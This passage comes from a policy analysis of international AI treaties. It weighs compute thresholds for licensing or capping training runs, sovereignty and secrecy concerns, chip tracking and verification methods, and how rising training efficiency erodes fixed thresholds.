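The lowest of these is one ten-thousandth of the EU's current threshold and one hundred-thousandth of the one in the American state laws. Al Ramiah and colleagues say that regulatory proposals often use 10^25 FLOP as the trigger for closer scrutiny.

Part of the difference comes from the effect of setting each threshold too low. A licensing threshold that is too low mainly causes delay, while one that is too high could let a dangerous model through unchecked, so there is reason to set it fairly low. Choosing a cap for a ban is harder, because a low cap also forbids harmless models.

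Scher and colleagues nevertheless choose a low cap because they think a mistake could lead to human extinction. They argue that the limit should be cautious because nobody knows how much compute would produce a dangerous model. They also expect better algorithms and data to make a model trained with 10^24 FLOP more capable by the time an agreement takes effect. Their cap is below the compute used to train some models that anyone could already download in 2025. By their figures, DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24.

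Trager and colleagues want to reduce a wide range of harms while the industry keeps growing. For that purpose, licensing models like these makes more sense than banning them. The two groups are unlikely to agree on a number until they agree on how dangerous the next models could be, and better ways of counting FLOP would not help.

A low threshold also covers far more people. At the speed assumed earlier, a single H100 would reach Miotti's lower threshold of 10^21 FLOP in about a month. A regulator would then have to deal with universities and small businesses as well as the few companies that train frontier models. Governments would find it easier to start with the largest runs, which involve fewer developers, each with the staff to answer questions.

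How a treaty defines an operation can matter as much as the compute threshold it sets. Miotti's draft counts only 32-bit operations, but developers now do most training with less precise 16-bit or even 8-bit numbers. A literal reading would therefore leave out most of the compute in a modern training run. The American state laws avoid this problem by counting all integer and floating-point operations.

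### Sovereignty

Many politicians will object to any arrangement that lets foreigners decide what their country's companies may build. *A Faction of AI Leaders Want to Outsource American Sovereignty*, an article in the newsletter The Dossier, makes this kind of objection to the *Pacing the Frontier* statement. It argues that nobody could check whether China was complying, so an agreement would slow down only the United States. It compares this to the Paris climate agreement, under which it says the United States promised steep cuts in emissions while China's could keep rising until about 2030.

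A common compute threshold would differ from this because the same number would apply to both countries. But a cap takes more from the country that is ahead, and Scher and colleagues admit that theirs would give up the American lead. Checking compliance in China would depend on the access its government allowed, and their draft requires both countries to admit inspectors.

The objection is weaker against certification. American officials would decide on every American licence, and Congress could reject the international standards if it accepted the loss of trade. The threat of losing trade would put real pressure on Congress, but countries already accept similar pressure in aviation, where a government can ban airlines from a country with poor safety oversight.

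Scher and colleagues' draft, by contrast, would give Chinese officials shared control of a council that could forbid American training runs, and would give the United States the same power over Chinese runs. Without an agreement, the United States has no say over a dangerous model that a Chinese company trains. A government that fears such a model might reasonably consider this a good exchange, but one that sees AI mainly as a source of wealth and power would not.

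### Commercial and military secrets

Licensing requires developers to show the licensing body how they build their models. Trager and colleagues would leave licensing to national regulators, partly because other countries might use an international agency to steal secrets, as some researchers believe happened with the International Atomic Energy Agency. Scher and colleagues also accept that the inspections they propose could leak sensitive information.

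The risk depends on what inspectors need to see. Some tests only require asking the model questions, while others require access to its internal workings. An international auditor could repeat the question-based tests without a copy of the model, and could review the FLOP total and the regulator's reasons for granting the licence.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes much closer supervision, with inspectors who work alongside laboratory staff and question them about their research. This would make secret training runs harder but could expose the methods that give a company its lead.

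Keeping outsiders away protects those methods but also makes a careless licence easier to hide. If no foreign official can see why the American regulator approved a run, China has to trust that the reasons were good. Certification therefore protects secrets best but gives rivals the least reassurance. Allies may accept that because they have other reasons to trust one another, but it is less likely to satisfy the United States and China.

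### Who would control an international agency

An agency that could stop any large training run would have great power over the economy and possibly over military strength. The Dossier expects that the same AI experts who signed *Pacing the Frontier* would staff it. The worry is reasonable, because most people with the necessary skills work for a few companies. Trager and colleagues also warn that an industry can capture the body that sets its standards. They recommend a board with members from civil society and from countries with and without advanced AI, and note that a permanent staff independent of the member states appears to help such organizations work well.

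Giving every country an equal vote would not remove the problem, because the most powerful ones might refuse to join. Trager and colleagues list several ways to give them more influence, including permanent seats, votes weighted by economic size, and consensus decision-making, which tends to favour powerful states in practice.

The think tank SCSP proposes a more unusual system, in which states together would have twice as many votes as non-state members. Each state's share would depend on how many qualifying AI companies it hosts, with at least one vote for every state. If the United States had six such companies, China had three, and six other countries had one each, the United States would have 40% of the states' votes, or about 27% of all votes. Non-state members would together have 33%, more than any country. If most of them were AI companies, the industry could become the largest bloc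 in the body that regulates it.

This system would also give governments a new reason to compete for AI companies, since each company would add to their votes. That would work against the body's purpose of reducing such competition, and several of the models discussed earlier suggest that more competitors make a race more dangerous.

Scher and colleagues propose a council with only two members, the United States and China, so that it can change the rules quickly. They expect to add other powerful states when necessary. But other countries would have to obey rules that the two members could relax together. If both had to agree on every decision, either could also block action against itself. Article III of a separate draft treaty, from *If Anyone Builds It*, makes it harder for two countries to relax the rules alone, because all parties elect the Executive Council and set overall policy. That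 council would have more legitimacy but might act more slowly.

In *Global AI Governance and the United Nations*, Ryan Nabil doubts that one organization could deal with AI's many different problems, and he would rather update existing UN institutions than create a global AI agency. His objection applies mostly to an agency with a very broad task. A body that dealt only with large training runs and the chips they use would have a much narrower task, and existing organizations could keep their work on matters such as privacy and employment.

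Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would create some risk of authoritarian rule, though they think the present race creates more. Their comparison is plausible if the race ends with one company or government in control of a superintelligent AI. It is less convincing if AI remains a powerful but ordinary technology, because the world would then have built a large inspection system and restricted scientific research to prevent a danger that never arose.

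### Military and intelligence projects

Trager and colleagues' proposal excludes AI that a state builds under its own direct authority for sensitive purposes, such as military or intelligence work. A company that sold an ordinary model to the army would still need a licence, but the defence ministry could direct the same training run in the same data centre without one.

Their reasons for this are practical. They expect the serious risks to appear first in private companies. Agreements on military technology also take longer to negotiate, and governments could use experience with civilian licensing to design military rules later.

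However, the exemption would leave out the competition that is hardest to control. In the two-state game, a larger gain from being the only state to undercut required a much larger penalty, and military advantage is the most likely source of such a gain. A government could keep its certificate, obey every rule for companies, and still race in secret with its own models. Its rivals would then have a reason to do the same.

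Miotti's treaty avoids this gap by covering every project, but to enforce it, inspectors would have to check the sites that governments guard most closely. A compromise might exempt military models from licensing but count the chips used for them towards a national limit. Inspectors would then not need to see the models or know their purpose. Governments would still have to let somebody count the chips at secret sites, and each would have to trust that the others had declared them all.

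## Tracking chips and checking training runs across borders

As the two-state game showed, a common rule stops states from undercutting one another only if they are likely enough to catch each other cheating. Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, warns that verification, or checking compliance, might be so difficult that AI agreements would be infeasible even if states agreed on the rules.

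Governments could now have inspectors track new chips from the factory and use satellites to find large data centres. Small hidden sites are much harder to find, and most methods of checking what a chip is doing are not ready. Those that are ready mostly involve letting inspectors into data centres, where they may learn more than the treaty requires.

*How to Catch a GPU*, by Raymond Koopmanschap and Otto Barten, starts from the principle that any group of chips large enough to break the rule must be supervised. (GPUs, or graphics processing units, are the family of chips that includes the H100.) Inspectors have three tasks: bring new chips under supervision, find the chips that already exist, and check what supervised chips do. Failure at one task can undo success at the others. For example, if inspectors monitored every chip that governments declared but missed a large hidden data centre,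 the treaty would restrain only the declared compute.

### Following a new chip to a registered data centre

An international registry could count nearly all the most advanced AI chips in the world by sending inspectors to a handful of plants. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes the processors, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron supplies the fast memory, and TSMC joins it to the processor in a single package, which no other company can yet do on a comparable scale. A treaty would also have to cover the Chinese factories that make less advanced chips.

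The registry would record the chip's serial number when it left the packaging plant. After that, the chip becomes harder to track. Its designer, such as Nvidia, may sell it directly to its end user or to a server builder such as Dell. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) explains that the designer may also sell through one of a few large distributors, which usually supply many smaller resellers around the world. Each seller would report the new owner, and the registry would treat the chip as missing until a registered data centre confirmed its arrival.

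Avellar and Grunewald recommend a similar registry for enforcing American export controls, and they expect such methods to help with future treaties. They compare several ways of confirming a chip's recorded location. Checking contracts and shipping papers is cheap, but they rate its effectiveness as low because people can forge them. They rate visits to the data centre as highly effective, but visits are expensive and people can still fool inspectors. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men linked to the server builder Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China and deceiving inspectors about it. Avellar and Grunewald conclude that inspectors should read equipment labels and also test whether the equipment works.

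Inspectors could also pick serial numbers at random and ask the owners to send those chips to a nearby office within 24 to 48 hours. If 1% of a country's chips had gone missing, 300 random requests would have a 95% chance of including at least one missing chip. Sending in the chips would add little work for data centres, which already replace faulty ones. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia chips, operators replaced about 0.45% a year.

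A cheaper way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a message. A server at a known location sends the message, and the chip signs its answer with a secret key. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the chip can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. Avellar and Grunewald cite figures suggesting that the software would cost less than $1 million to develop and the servers $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year to run. Engineers have built a simple version for the H100, and Nvidia is developing its own for its newer Blackwell chips. The method works only once a data centre has installed and connected the chip, so it can't follow a chip in transit. It also depends on the key staying secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that chips will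 probably need better protection against tampering first.

Getting governments to agree on chip tracking may be harder than building the technology. In March 2026 a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved the Chip Security Act, which would require location checks on exported AI chips. Free Times' *U.S. Bans Anthropic Models as AI Arms Race Drives Need for Verification* (2026) describes China as sceptical of Western verification technology, and mentions a rebuke to Nvidia in 2025 after American lawmakers suggested tracking chips and disabling them remotely. A system that runs on Nvidia's servers might satisfy the American government, but China would probably want to help design and operate any system it had to rely on.

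Koopmanschap and Barten expect tracking chips to be technically manageable, mainly because so few factories make them. If the tracking system failed, governments could stop production until they had repaired the system. A factory for frontier chips is currently too large and complex to build in secret. However, they leave out legal, commercial and political obstacles, and stopping production would cost the chip companies and their customers a lot of money.

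### Finding the chips that already exist

A registry started now would miss the millions of chips already in use. Governments would declare most of them when they joined the treaty, and inspectors would then look for any undeclared chips.

The research group Epoch AI has shown how much outsiders can learn from public sources such as building permits, company documents and satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it located facilities holding about 3 million (15%) of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, and traced 15.7 million of the total to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without identifying the owners, and 3.36 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers.

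Inspectors could find more than the 15%, because Epoch AI looked only for large sites and had no right to demand records. Koopmanschap and Barten think that further work could trace many of the 4.5 million chips too, leaving roughly a million unaccounted for. If these were all H100s in one place, they could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about three days. But they would need about a gigawatt of electricity, as much as a large power station produces, so they would be hard to hide together, and the danger is from smaller groups of chips.

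Satellite images reliably reveal data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts (MW), enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. Data centres this large need cooling equipment that is unusual for buildings of their size, while smaller ones look more like ordinary commercial buildings. One program for recognizing data centres in satellite images found every site above 10 MW in its sample and missed all the smaller ones. The next table combines these findings with the training speed assumed earlier.

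| Size of site | Power | Would satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Time to reach 10^25 FLOP | Time to reach 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | 10 MW | Usually | 3 days | 29 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 H100s | 1 MW | Doubtful | 29 days | 9.5 months | 8 years |
| 100 H100s | 0.1 MW | Very unlikely | 9.5 months | 8 years | 79 years |

A single site small enough to escape notice would need more than nine months to exceed a threshold of 10^26 FLOP. A site with a tenth as many chips could exceed the 10^24 FLOP cap that Scher and colleagues propose in a month. A high threshold is therefore much easier to enforce, while enforcing a low one depends almost entirely on knowing where the chips went. But governments will face pressure to lower a high threshold as training becomes more efficient.

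Even a high threshold is not safe if several data centres can train one model together. Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, and think inspectors may have to monitor fairly small sites.

Electricity records are of limited help in detecting AI training. Worldwide, between 335 and 1,325 data centres probably use more than 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 use more than 0.1 MW. Some factories also use steady power day and night. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, published in April 2026, reports that power use alone can't distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. The same paper found no published study of how often monitoring power use would raise a false alarm.

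These estimates also assume that nobody is deliberately hiding the site. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out hidden data centres with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although they think one at the top of that range would be difficult to conceal. Intelligence agencies may find more than public researchers can, and somebody who works at the site may report it. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower protections and staff interviews to be effective, partly because other agreements have used them. A large site is more likely to be reported because more people know about it.

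Until the early 1990s, the International Atomic Energy Agency concentrated on the nuclear sites that countries declared, and it missed Iraq's secret weapons programme. The agency then began to consider everything it could learn about a country's nuclear activities, as Avellar and Grunewald recount. AI inspectors would likewise need freedom to investigate purchases, power contracts and tips that don't match the registry.

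If chip tracking worked, finding hidden chips would become easier with time. No new chips could reach hidden sites, so inspectors would be looking for a fixed stock of ageing ones. Uncertainty would be greatest at the start of the treaty, when governments would also have the least experience of trusting one another.

### Checking what supervised chips do

Inspectors who know how many chips a data centre has can estimate the most computation its operator could hide. At the speed assumed earlier, ten thousand H100s can perform about 10^25 FLOP in 30 days. If inspectors can confirm that 95% of the chips' working time went to permitted jobs, the remaining 5% could provide about 5 × 10^23 FLOP. That is half of the 10^24 cap, so an operator who put all the unconfirmed time into one run could pass the cap in the second month. This method, which Scher and Thiergart call compute accounting, depends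 on how much of the chips' time inspectors can confirm.

Before a large computing job, the operator would first declare to inspectors which chips it would use, for how long and for what purpose. Inspectors could then count the chips and install cameras, which requires no new technology. Scher and Thiergart emphasize that physical access can often replace technical methods that don't exist yet.

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed that inspectors use training records to check whether a declared training run took place. The developer would keep the training data, the settings and copies of the model saved at regular intervals. An inspector would choose an interval at random, start from the copy saved at its beginning and repeat the training, which should produce the copy saved at its end. If 5% of the intervals were false, checking 59 at random would give a 95% chance of finding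 at least one false interval. For a run with 10,000 intervals, this would mean repeating about 0.6% of the work.

It is hard to agree on where to repeat a sample of the training run. The developer won't want to hand its data and model to a rival country, and the inspectors won't want to rely on the developer's own computers. Scher and Thiergart suggest a data centre that both sides trust not to leak information or falsify results, but admit this is "a tall order". Repeating samples also verifies only the recorded work, so inspectors still have to account for the rest of the chips' time.

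Monitoring built into the chips could avoid some of this copying. In one design, a secure processor beside each AI chip would take snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared job. Inspectors might learn only whether the two matched. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart thought engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips, but they warned that current chips might not be secure enough against a determined government. In July 2026, Koopmanschap and Barten still described solutions of this general kind as unfinished.

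Inspectors can use instruments outside the chip, such as sensors on its power supply or network cables, without having to trust its manufacturer. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) describes a way to record all the data that enters and leaves a group of chips. Inspectors could use the records as evidence in later checks, but the method doesn't help find undeclared chips. Inspectors could also limit the connections between groups. In Scher and Thiergart's example, 128 chips have fast connections to one another but a slow one to the outside. A model running on them can still answer users' questions, but the chips can't efficiently join a larger training run.

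Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested whether the electric current going into a GPU shows what the GPU is doing. He recorded 23.4 hours of current while the GPU was idle, training a model or running one for users. A detection program learned only from recordings of the GPU idling or running finished models, which the test treated as permitted work. It then flagged at least 99.9% of the short stretches of training, including training disguised in five different ways. When monitoring continuously, it detected all 188 episodes of one kind of disguised training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work.

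Those results are encouraging, but they don't show that the method would work in a data centre. At the same false-alarm rate, separate monitors on 10,000 GPUs would raise more than 1,000 false alarms an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms from single chips, since a large training run uses thousands at once, but Kimpson's results don't show how well this would work. The monitor also needs a trustworthy recording of permitted work to learn from, and a corrupted recording can make it miss training without warning. The experiment treated all training as forbidden, but a licensing treaty would allow smaller runs, so inspectors would have to measure the size of a run as well as detect it.

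The next table summarizes how ready the main methods are, based on Scher and Thiergart, Avellar and Grunewald, and Kimpson.

| Method | What it can confirm | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Visits and cameras | Which chips are at a declared site | Usable now, with access to the site |
| Location checks by signal delay | Roughly where a connected chip is | Simple version built; could be in use within about a year |
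| Repeating samples of training | That declared work took place | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processors on or beside chips | That a chip is doing its declared job | Needs further development and testing |
| Sensors on the power supply | Whether a chip is training a model | Early experiments |

No single method is good enough, so researchers usually propose several together. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers, including checks on the chip, checks outside it, and information from people such as whistleblowers. A 2025 study by Harack and colleagues at Oxford also combines all of these, according to Koopmanschap and Barten's comparison. Three independent checks that each caught half of all violations would together catch 87.5%. The figure would be lower if one weakness affected several checks at once.

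If a treaty took effect before these tools were ready, inspectors could order an operator to switch off any chips whose work they couldn't check. This would be reliable but very expensive. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, points out that better tools would let data centres switch their chips back on, which would make a treaty less costly and therefore more likely. By this argument, governments have a reason to pay for the research before they agree on any limits.

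### Audited accounts of a company's compute

*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), published by the AI Futures Project in November 2026, proposes a way to check how companies divide their compute. Each company would log every job, with the chips it used and for how long. The company would sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and an independent auditor would check them. In the paper's example, a company puts 64% of its compute into making models more capable and 19% into serving customers. It could slow down by cutting the share for making models more capable to 19% and raising the share for serving customers to 51%.

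These accounts would address a weakness of licences for large training runs. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that if a rule delays only the training runs, researchers will keep finding better methods in the meantime. Once a company gets permission to train, it can apply them all at once, and progress may jump. A limit on the share of compute used for capability research would slow the search for those methods too. It would also come closer than a safety requirement to the limit on speed that Gan recommends.

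But the accounts would not replace chip tracking. Lifland explains that auditors have to confirm both that the visible compute is used as the company claims and that the company has no hidden compute. Somebody must also decide which work makes models more capable. Dean and Larsen acknowledge that this is hard to define, since the same experiment can help with both safety and capability. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has also pointed out that compute accounting has no generally accepted standard.

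Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method would withstand serious attempts to mislead auditors, but they claim that extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. In the accompanying blog post, they write that they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan (Larsen and Dean, 2026). Until auditors have tried the plan in a real company, the 6% is best treated as a target.

Accounts with an error of that size could support a limit on the overall pace of research, but they couldn't rule out a single forbidden training run. Suppose the error is 6% of a company's total compute. A company that reported using 15% of its compute for capability research might really be using 21%, still far below the 64% in the example. But if the company had a million H100s, 6% of their output would be about 6 × 10^25 FLOP a month, enough for an unlicensed run of 10^26 FLOP in seven weeks.

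### When better checks expose more secrets

The methods governments could use today also reveal the most. An inspector who walks through a data centre to count chips may also see how the company has connected them and which ones serve the military. Methods that report only whether a chip is complying need more research.

Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, argues that this conflict can reinforce itself. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare all training runs above a threshold and allow each other to monitor them. Fear of spying leads each government to restrict access, and the restrictions leave doubt about compliance. Domestic opponents use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which increase the fear of spying.

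His historical example is the attempt to ban all nuclear tests. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year and the United States wanted seven. Only underground tests required inspections, because instruments couldn't always distinguish them from earthquakes, but inspectors could also be spies. The two sides failed to agree on a complete ban, and the treaty they signed that year left out underground tests.

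The conflict is worse for some technologies than for others. Daley takes an example from *Dual Use Deception* (2023), in which the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe examine how civilian uses of a technology complicate arms control. Missile silos are large, stay in one place and have no civilian use, so other countries can count them from a distance. Equipment that makes biological weapons can also make beer or vaccines, so inspectors have to enter ordinary businesses. AI falls between the two. A large data centre is easy to see, but the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies.

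As AI systems get better at analysing data, they can find more violations, but they can also make the problem worse by inferring secrets from harmless-looking reports. For example, a long series of reports on chip use might reveal how often a company runs experiments. A government also has to consider what its rival could learn from the same data with more powerful future systems.

Daley suggests designing the checks to separate evidence of compliance from other information. The inspected country should be able to confirm what information the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. Some start-ups are working on this. According to Free Times, Lucid Computing's software is supposed to tell outsiders only whether a chip is training a model. Daley cites research that measured and reduced leaks of other information in six limited tasks, but nobody has shown that an entire inspection system could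 resist a hostile government.

Daley also recommends that both countries test the methods together before they negotiate. An international group of scientists did this for the nuclear test ban and developed ideas that the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty later used, but the work took two decades. Daley wants much shorter rounds of testing for AI, possibly beginning with unofficial ones. Before either government commits to a position, these rounds could establish what each method detects, what it reveals and how fast it works. The methods must be fast because a check is too late if it finds a forbidden run after the developer has copied the finished model.

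AI companies have similar worries about auditors in their own countries. In October 2026, РБК-Україна's *Контроль замість безпеки*, citing Reuters, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted some control over what outside assessors published because they feared leaks of trade secrets. More than 200 researchers signed an open letter demanding that such assessments be fully independent. Companies that hesitate to let auditors they chose themselves publish freely will probably resist inspectors from a rival country even more.

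The remaining disagreement is about what chance of missing a hidden training run is acceptable. Researchers can estimate that chance, but governments have to decide whether to accept it. A treaty can deter violations without being certain to detect them, so opponents would be too strict if they treated any gap in detection as proof that it can't work. That standard is more reasonable if a single successful violation could give a country a permanent lead or cause a catastrophe, because no later penalty would undo the damage.

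## Keeping a compute threshold accurate as AI becomes more efficient

Developers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less compute, so models below a fixed compute threshold become more capable over time. To keep up, the parties to a treaty would have to lower the threshold much more often than governments usually amend treaties. Some treaties have faster procedures that could help. But a lower threshold covers more developers and smaller groups of chips, and no threshold on training compute can limit how much more capable a model becomes by using extra compute while it runs.

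### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, which is roughly a threefold improvement each year. If efficiency improves by a factor of r each year, the compute needed after t years is today's figure divided by r^t.

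The table applies this to a capability that takes 10^25 FLOP today. It uses the training speed assumed earlier and a price of about $31,000 per H100, based on Scher and colleagues' figure of $500,000 for sixteen.

| Yearly improvement | Compute needed after two years | H100s for a one-month run | Cost of the chips | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $310 million | Never |
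| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP | 1,100 | $35 million | 25 months |
| 6 times | 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP | 280 | $9 million | 15 months |
| 16 times | 3.9 × 10^22 FLOP | 40 | $1.2 million | 10 months |

Only the threefold rate comes from Ho and colleagues, and it is uncertain. They estimate that the required compute halves every 5 to 14 months, so after two years it could be anywhere from 3.6 × 10^23 to 3 × 10^24 FLOP. A sixfold rate is slightly faster than this range allows. A sixteenfold rate, or halving every three months, is far outside the range and is included as a stress test.

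Progress may have sped up since their data ended in 2023. OpenAI's models learned to predict text much better in 2026, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. The company attributes this mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and partly to automation. The improvement doesn't show how fast efficiency is rising, because some of it came from more compute, but it is a reason not to build a treaty around the threefold rate.

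### Gains after the main training run

Ho and colleagues measured how well models predict text, which models learn during pretraining, the first and usually largest stage of training. Developers then improve the model through post-training, which includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The American state laws count the compute for later fine-tuning, but this helps little if a small amount of extra training makes a model much more capable. A model pretrained with 9 × 10^25 FLOP could receive another 5 × 10^24 and stay below the laws' threshold of 10^26.

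OpenAI's figures show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concludes that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, nearly all the company's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. The figures come from a small set of test data, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the way OpenAI measured them explains the shape of the trend, though Mowshowitz doubts this.

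Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer, so they use more compute during inference, which is the running of a finished model. According to *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety*, OpenAI attributed most of the improvement in its first reasoning models to longer chains and better training in producing them. At its highest setting, the company's o3 model cost about $3,000 per puzzle on a visual reasoning test.

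That can be a lot of money for one answer, but it is very little compute compared with training. The 400-billion-parameter model described earlier needs about two operations per parameter to produce a token, or 8 × 10^11 FLOP. Making 1,000 attempts at a problem, each 100,000 tokens long, would take 8 × 10^19 FLOP, about 1/450,000 of the model's training compute. A regulator who tested the model with a single short attempt might license it without learning what it could do with 1,000 long attempts.

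Adding inference to the total would not solve this. If 100 million people each had the same model write 10,000 tokens a day, the model would use 10^25 FLOP in less than two weeks without becoming any more capable. A licence could instead require tests with a large amount of inference compute, and further tests if users began running the model with more. Chip tracking would also help, because running thousands of copies of a model takes many chips.

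Researchers were already debating problems like these in 2024. Sara Hooker argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* that thresholds as governments had written them would probably fail to reduce risk. Heim and Koessler defended compute as a first filter the same year and, according to Scholefield and colleagues, suggested revising the threshold as often as every couple of months.

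Reasoning models have since strengthened Hooker's case against relying on training compute alone. But California, New York and Illinois all adopted compute thresholds after she made it, which suggests lawmakers found no better first filter. Even California's yearly review is much less frequent than Heim and Koessler wanted.

### Lowering the threshold or leaving it alone

Suppose a treaty requires a licence above 10^25 FLOP because models trained with that much compute can help someone make a biological weapon. If efficiency improves sixfold each year, the parties would have to lower the threshold to 2.8 × 10^23 FLOP within two years to keep covering models with that ability. They would then have to license universities and start-ups that could afford $9 million of chips, and inspectors would have to find sites too small to show up reliably on satellite images.

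If the parties left the threshold unchanged, a training run just below it would produce a model as capable as one that takes 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP to train today, which is well above the threshold in the American state laws. Companies could compete at that level without a licence, and governments could again attract them with weak rules.

If Scher and colleagues' restrictions on research slowed gains in AI efficiency, their thresholds would stay accurate for longer. But they admit that new development methods could make the agreement less effective, and a secret research project needs far fewer chips than a frontier training run.

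Covering only the largest runs could also be justified, because big developers benefit from better algorithms too and will usually be the first to discover a new ability. At the sixfold rate, a developer with a tenth of the compute would follow about 15 months later. In that time, governments could repair vulnerable software or tighten controls on companies that sell synthetic DNA. The delay would be much less useful against an AI that nobody can control, because there may be no comparable defence by the time the smaller developer catches up.

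Which way a threshold should move therefore depends on its purpose. The parties can raise it as the largest runs grow if they want early warning of new abilities, but they have to lower it to control an ability they already know is dangerous. A treaty could do both by requiring full licensing for the largest runs and simpler registration for runs above a lower, falling threshold. That would limit the burden on small developers, but governments would still have to decide what to do if a registered run looked dangerous.

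### Changing the number faster than a treaty

Under the Vienna Convention's default rules, an amendment binds only the parties that accept it. If only some parties accepted a lower threshold, the treaty would no longer set a common rule, and companies could move to countries that kept the higher threshold.

Ratification can also take years. In October 2016, the parties to the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer, agreed to add refrigerant gases called HFCs. This Kigali Amendment took effect in January 2019, the earliest date its text allowed, but China did not accept it until 2021 and the United States until 2022. If AI became three times as efficient each year, a capability that needs 10^25 FLOP would need only 1.4 × 10^22 after six years.

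Shipping treaties use a faster method called tacit acceptance, which treats silence as consent. Under the International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (1974), most technical amendments pass unless more than a third of the parties object, or parties with at least half of the world's merchant tonnage do. Governments normally have two years to object, and always at least one, and the change takes effect six months later. If an AI treaty weighted objections by each state's share of chips instead of shipping tonnage, the United States alone could probably block any change. A state that objects can also exempt itself even when the amendment passes, which would be a serious weakness in a treaty meant to stop states from undercutting each other on safety.

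The Montreal Protocol allows no such exemption when its parties adjust the limits on gases it already covers. They try to reach consensus, but if that fails, a two-thirds vote can decide for everyone, as long as it includes a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other countries voting. In September 2007 the parties brought forward the phase-out of another group of gases, HCFCs, and the new dates bound every party by May 2008.

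The next table shows how much efficiency improves during each of these delays. The last row assumes a technical body that can change the threshold in a month.

| Procedure | Adoption to effect | Who is bound | Efficiency gain at 3 times a year | At 6 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary amendment (Kigali) | 26 months or more | States that ratify | 11 times | about 50 times |
| Tacit acceptance | At least 18 months | States that don't object | 5 times | 15 times |
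| Montreal adjustment of 2007 | 8 months | Every party | 2 times | 3 times |
| Technical body | 1 month | Every party | 1.1 times | 1.2 times |

The actual delays are longer because governments first have to propose and negotiate each change. Adjustments under the Montreal Protocol require six months' notice before the meeting. In *The AI race needs global rules, not voluntary promises*, the engineering professor Fauchet (2026) expects any AI standard to need revisiting within a year or two. At the sixfold annual rate, a threshold would be 6 times too high after one year and 36 times too high after two. Miotti's draft treaty would have the parties meet at least once a year to review the threshold, which is better but still slow if progress is fast.

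According to Scholefield and colleagues, the EU AI Act, President Biden's executive order and SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed, all left threshold revisions to an agency. In Scher and colleagues' plan for an international agreement, a technical body would coordinate the restrictions, and the parties could change the thresholds after the agreement took effect. But an international body could then change the law for companies in countries that had voted against the change.

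National courts may refuse to enforce later changes to the threshold. In *NRDC v. EPA* (2006), a US federal appeals court held that it could not enforce later decisions by the Montreal Protocol's parties as domestic law. That case was about exemptions for a pesticide, not a formal adjustment. Still, each party to an AI treaty would need a law that automatically adopted the current threshold, or its legislature would have to pass every change.

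As a compromise, the treaty could let the technical body move the licensing threshold within a range, perhaps up to tenfold a year, and leave any change to a cap to the governments. The treaty could also lower the threshold on a fixed schedule unless the parties voted to stop. If the schedule assumed that efficiency improved threefold a year and the real rate was sixfold, the threshold would be four times too high after two years, compared with 36 times too high if it had been left unchanged.

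All these procedures work best for changing a number. The parties to the Montreal Protocol could adjust the dates for HCFCs quickly because the treaty already covered them, but adding HFCs required a full amendment. An AI treaty that defined its trigger only as training compute would also need a full amendment if the parties later wanted to regulate inference.

### Triggers other than compute

A test of dangerous capabilities would not need adjusting as training became more efficient. A treaty covering every model that could plan a cyberattack of a certain difficulty, for example, would apply regardless of how much compute the model took to train. But the number of developers covered would still grow. PauseAI's proposal includes models likely to be more capable than GPT-4, which few companies could build in 2023 and many can build now.

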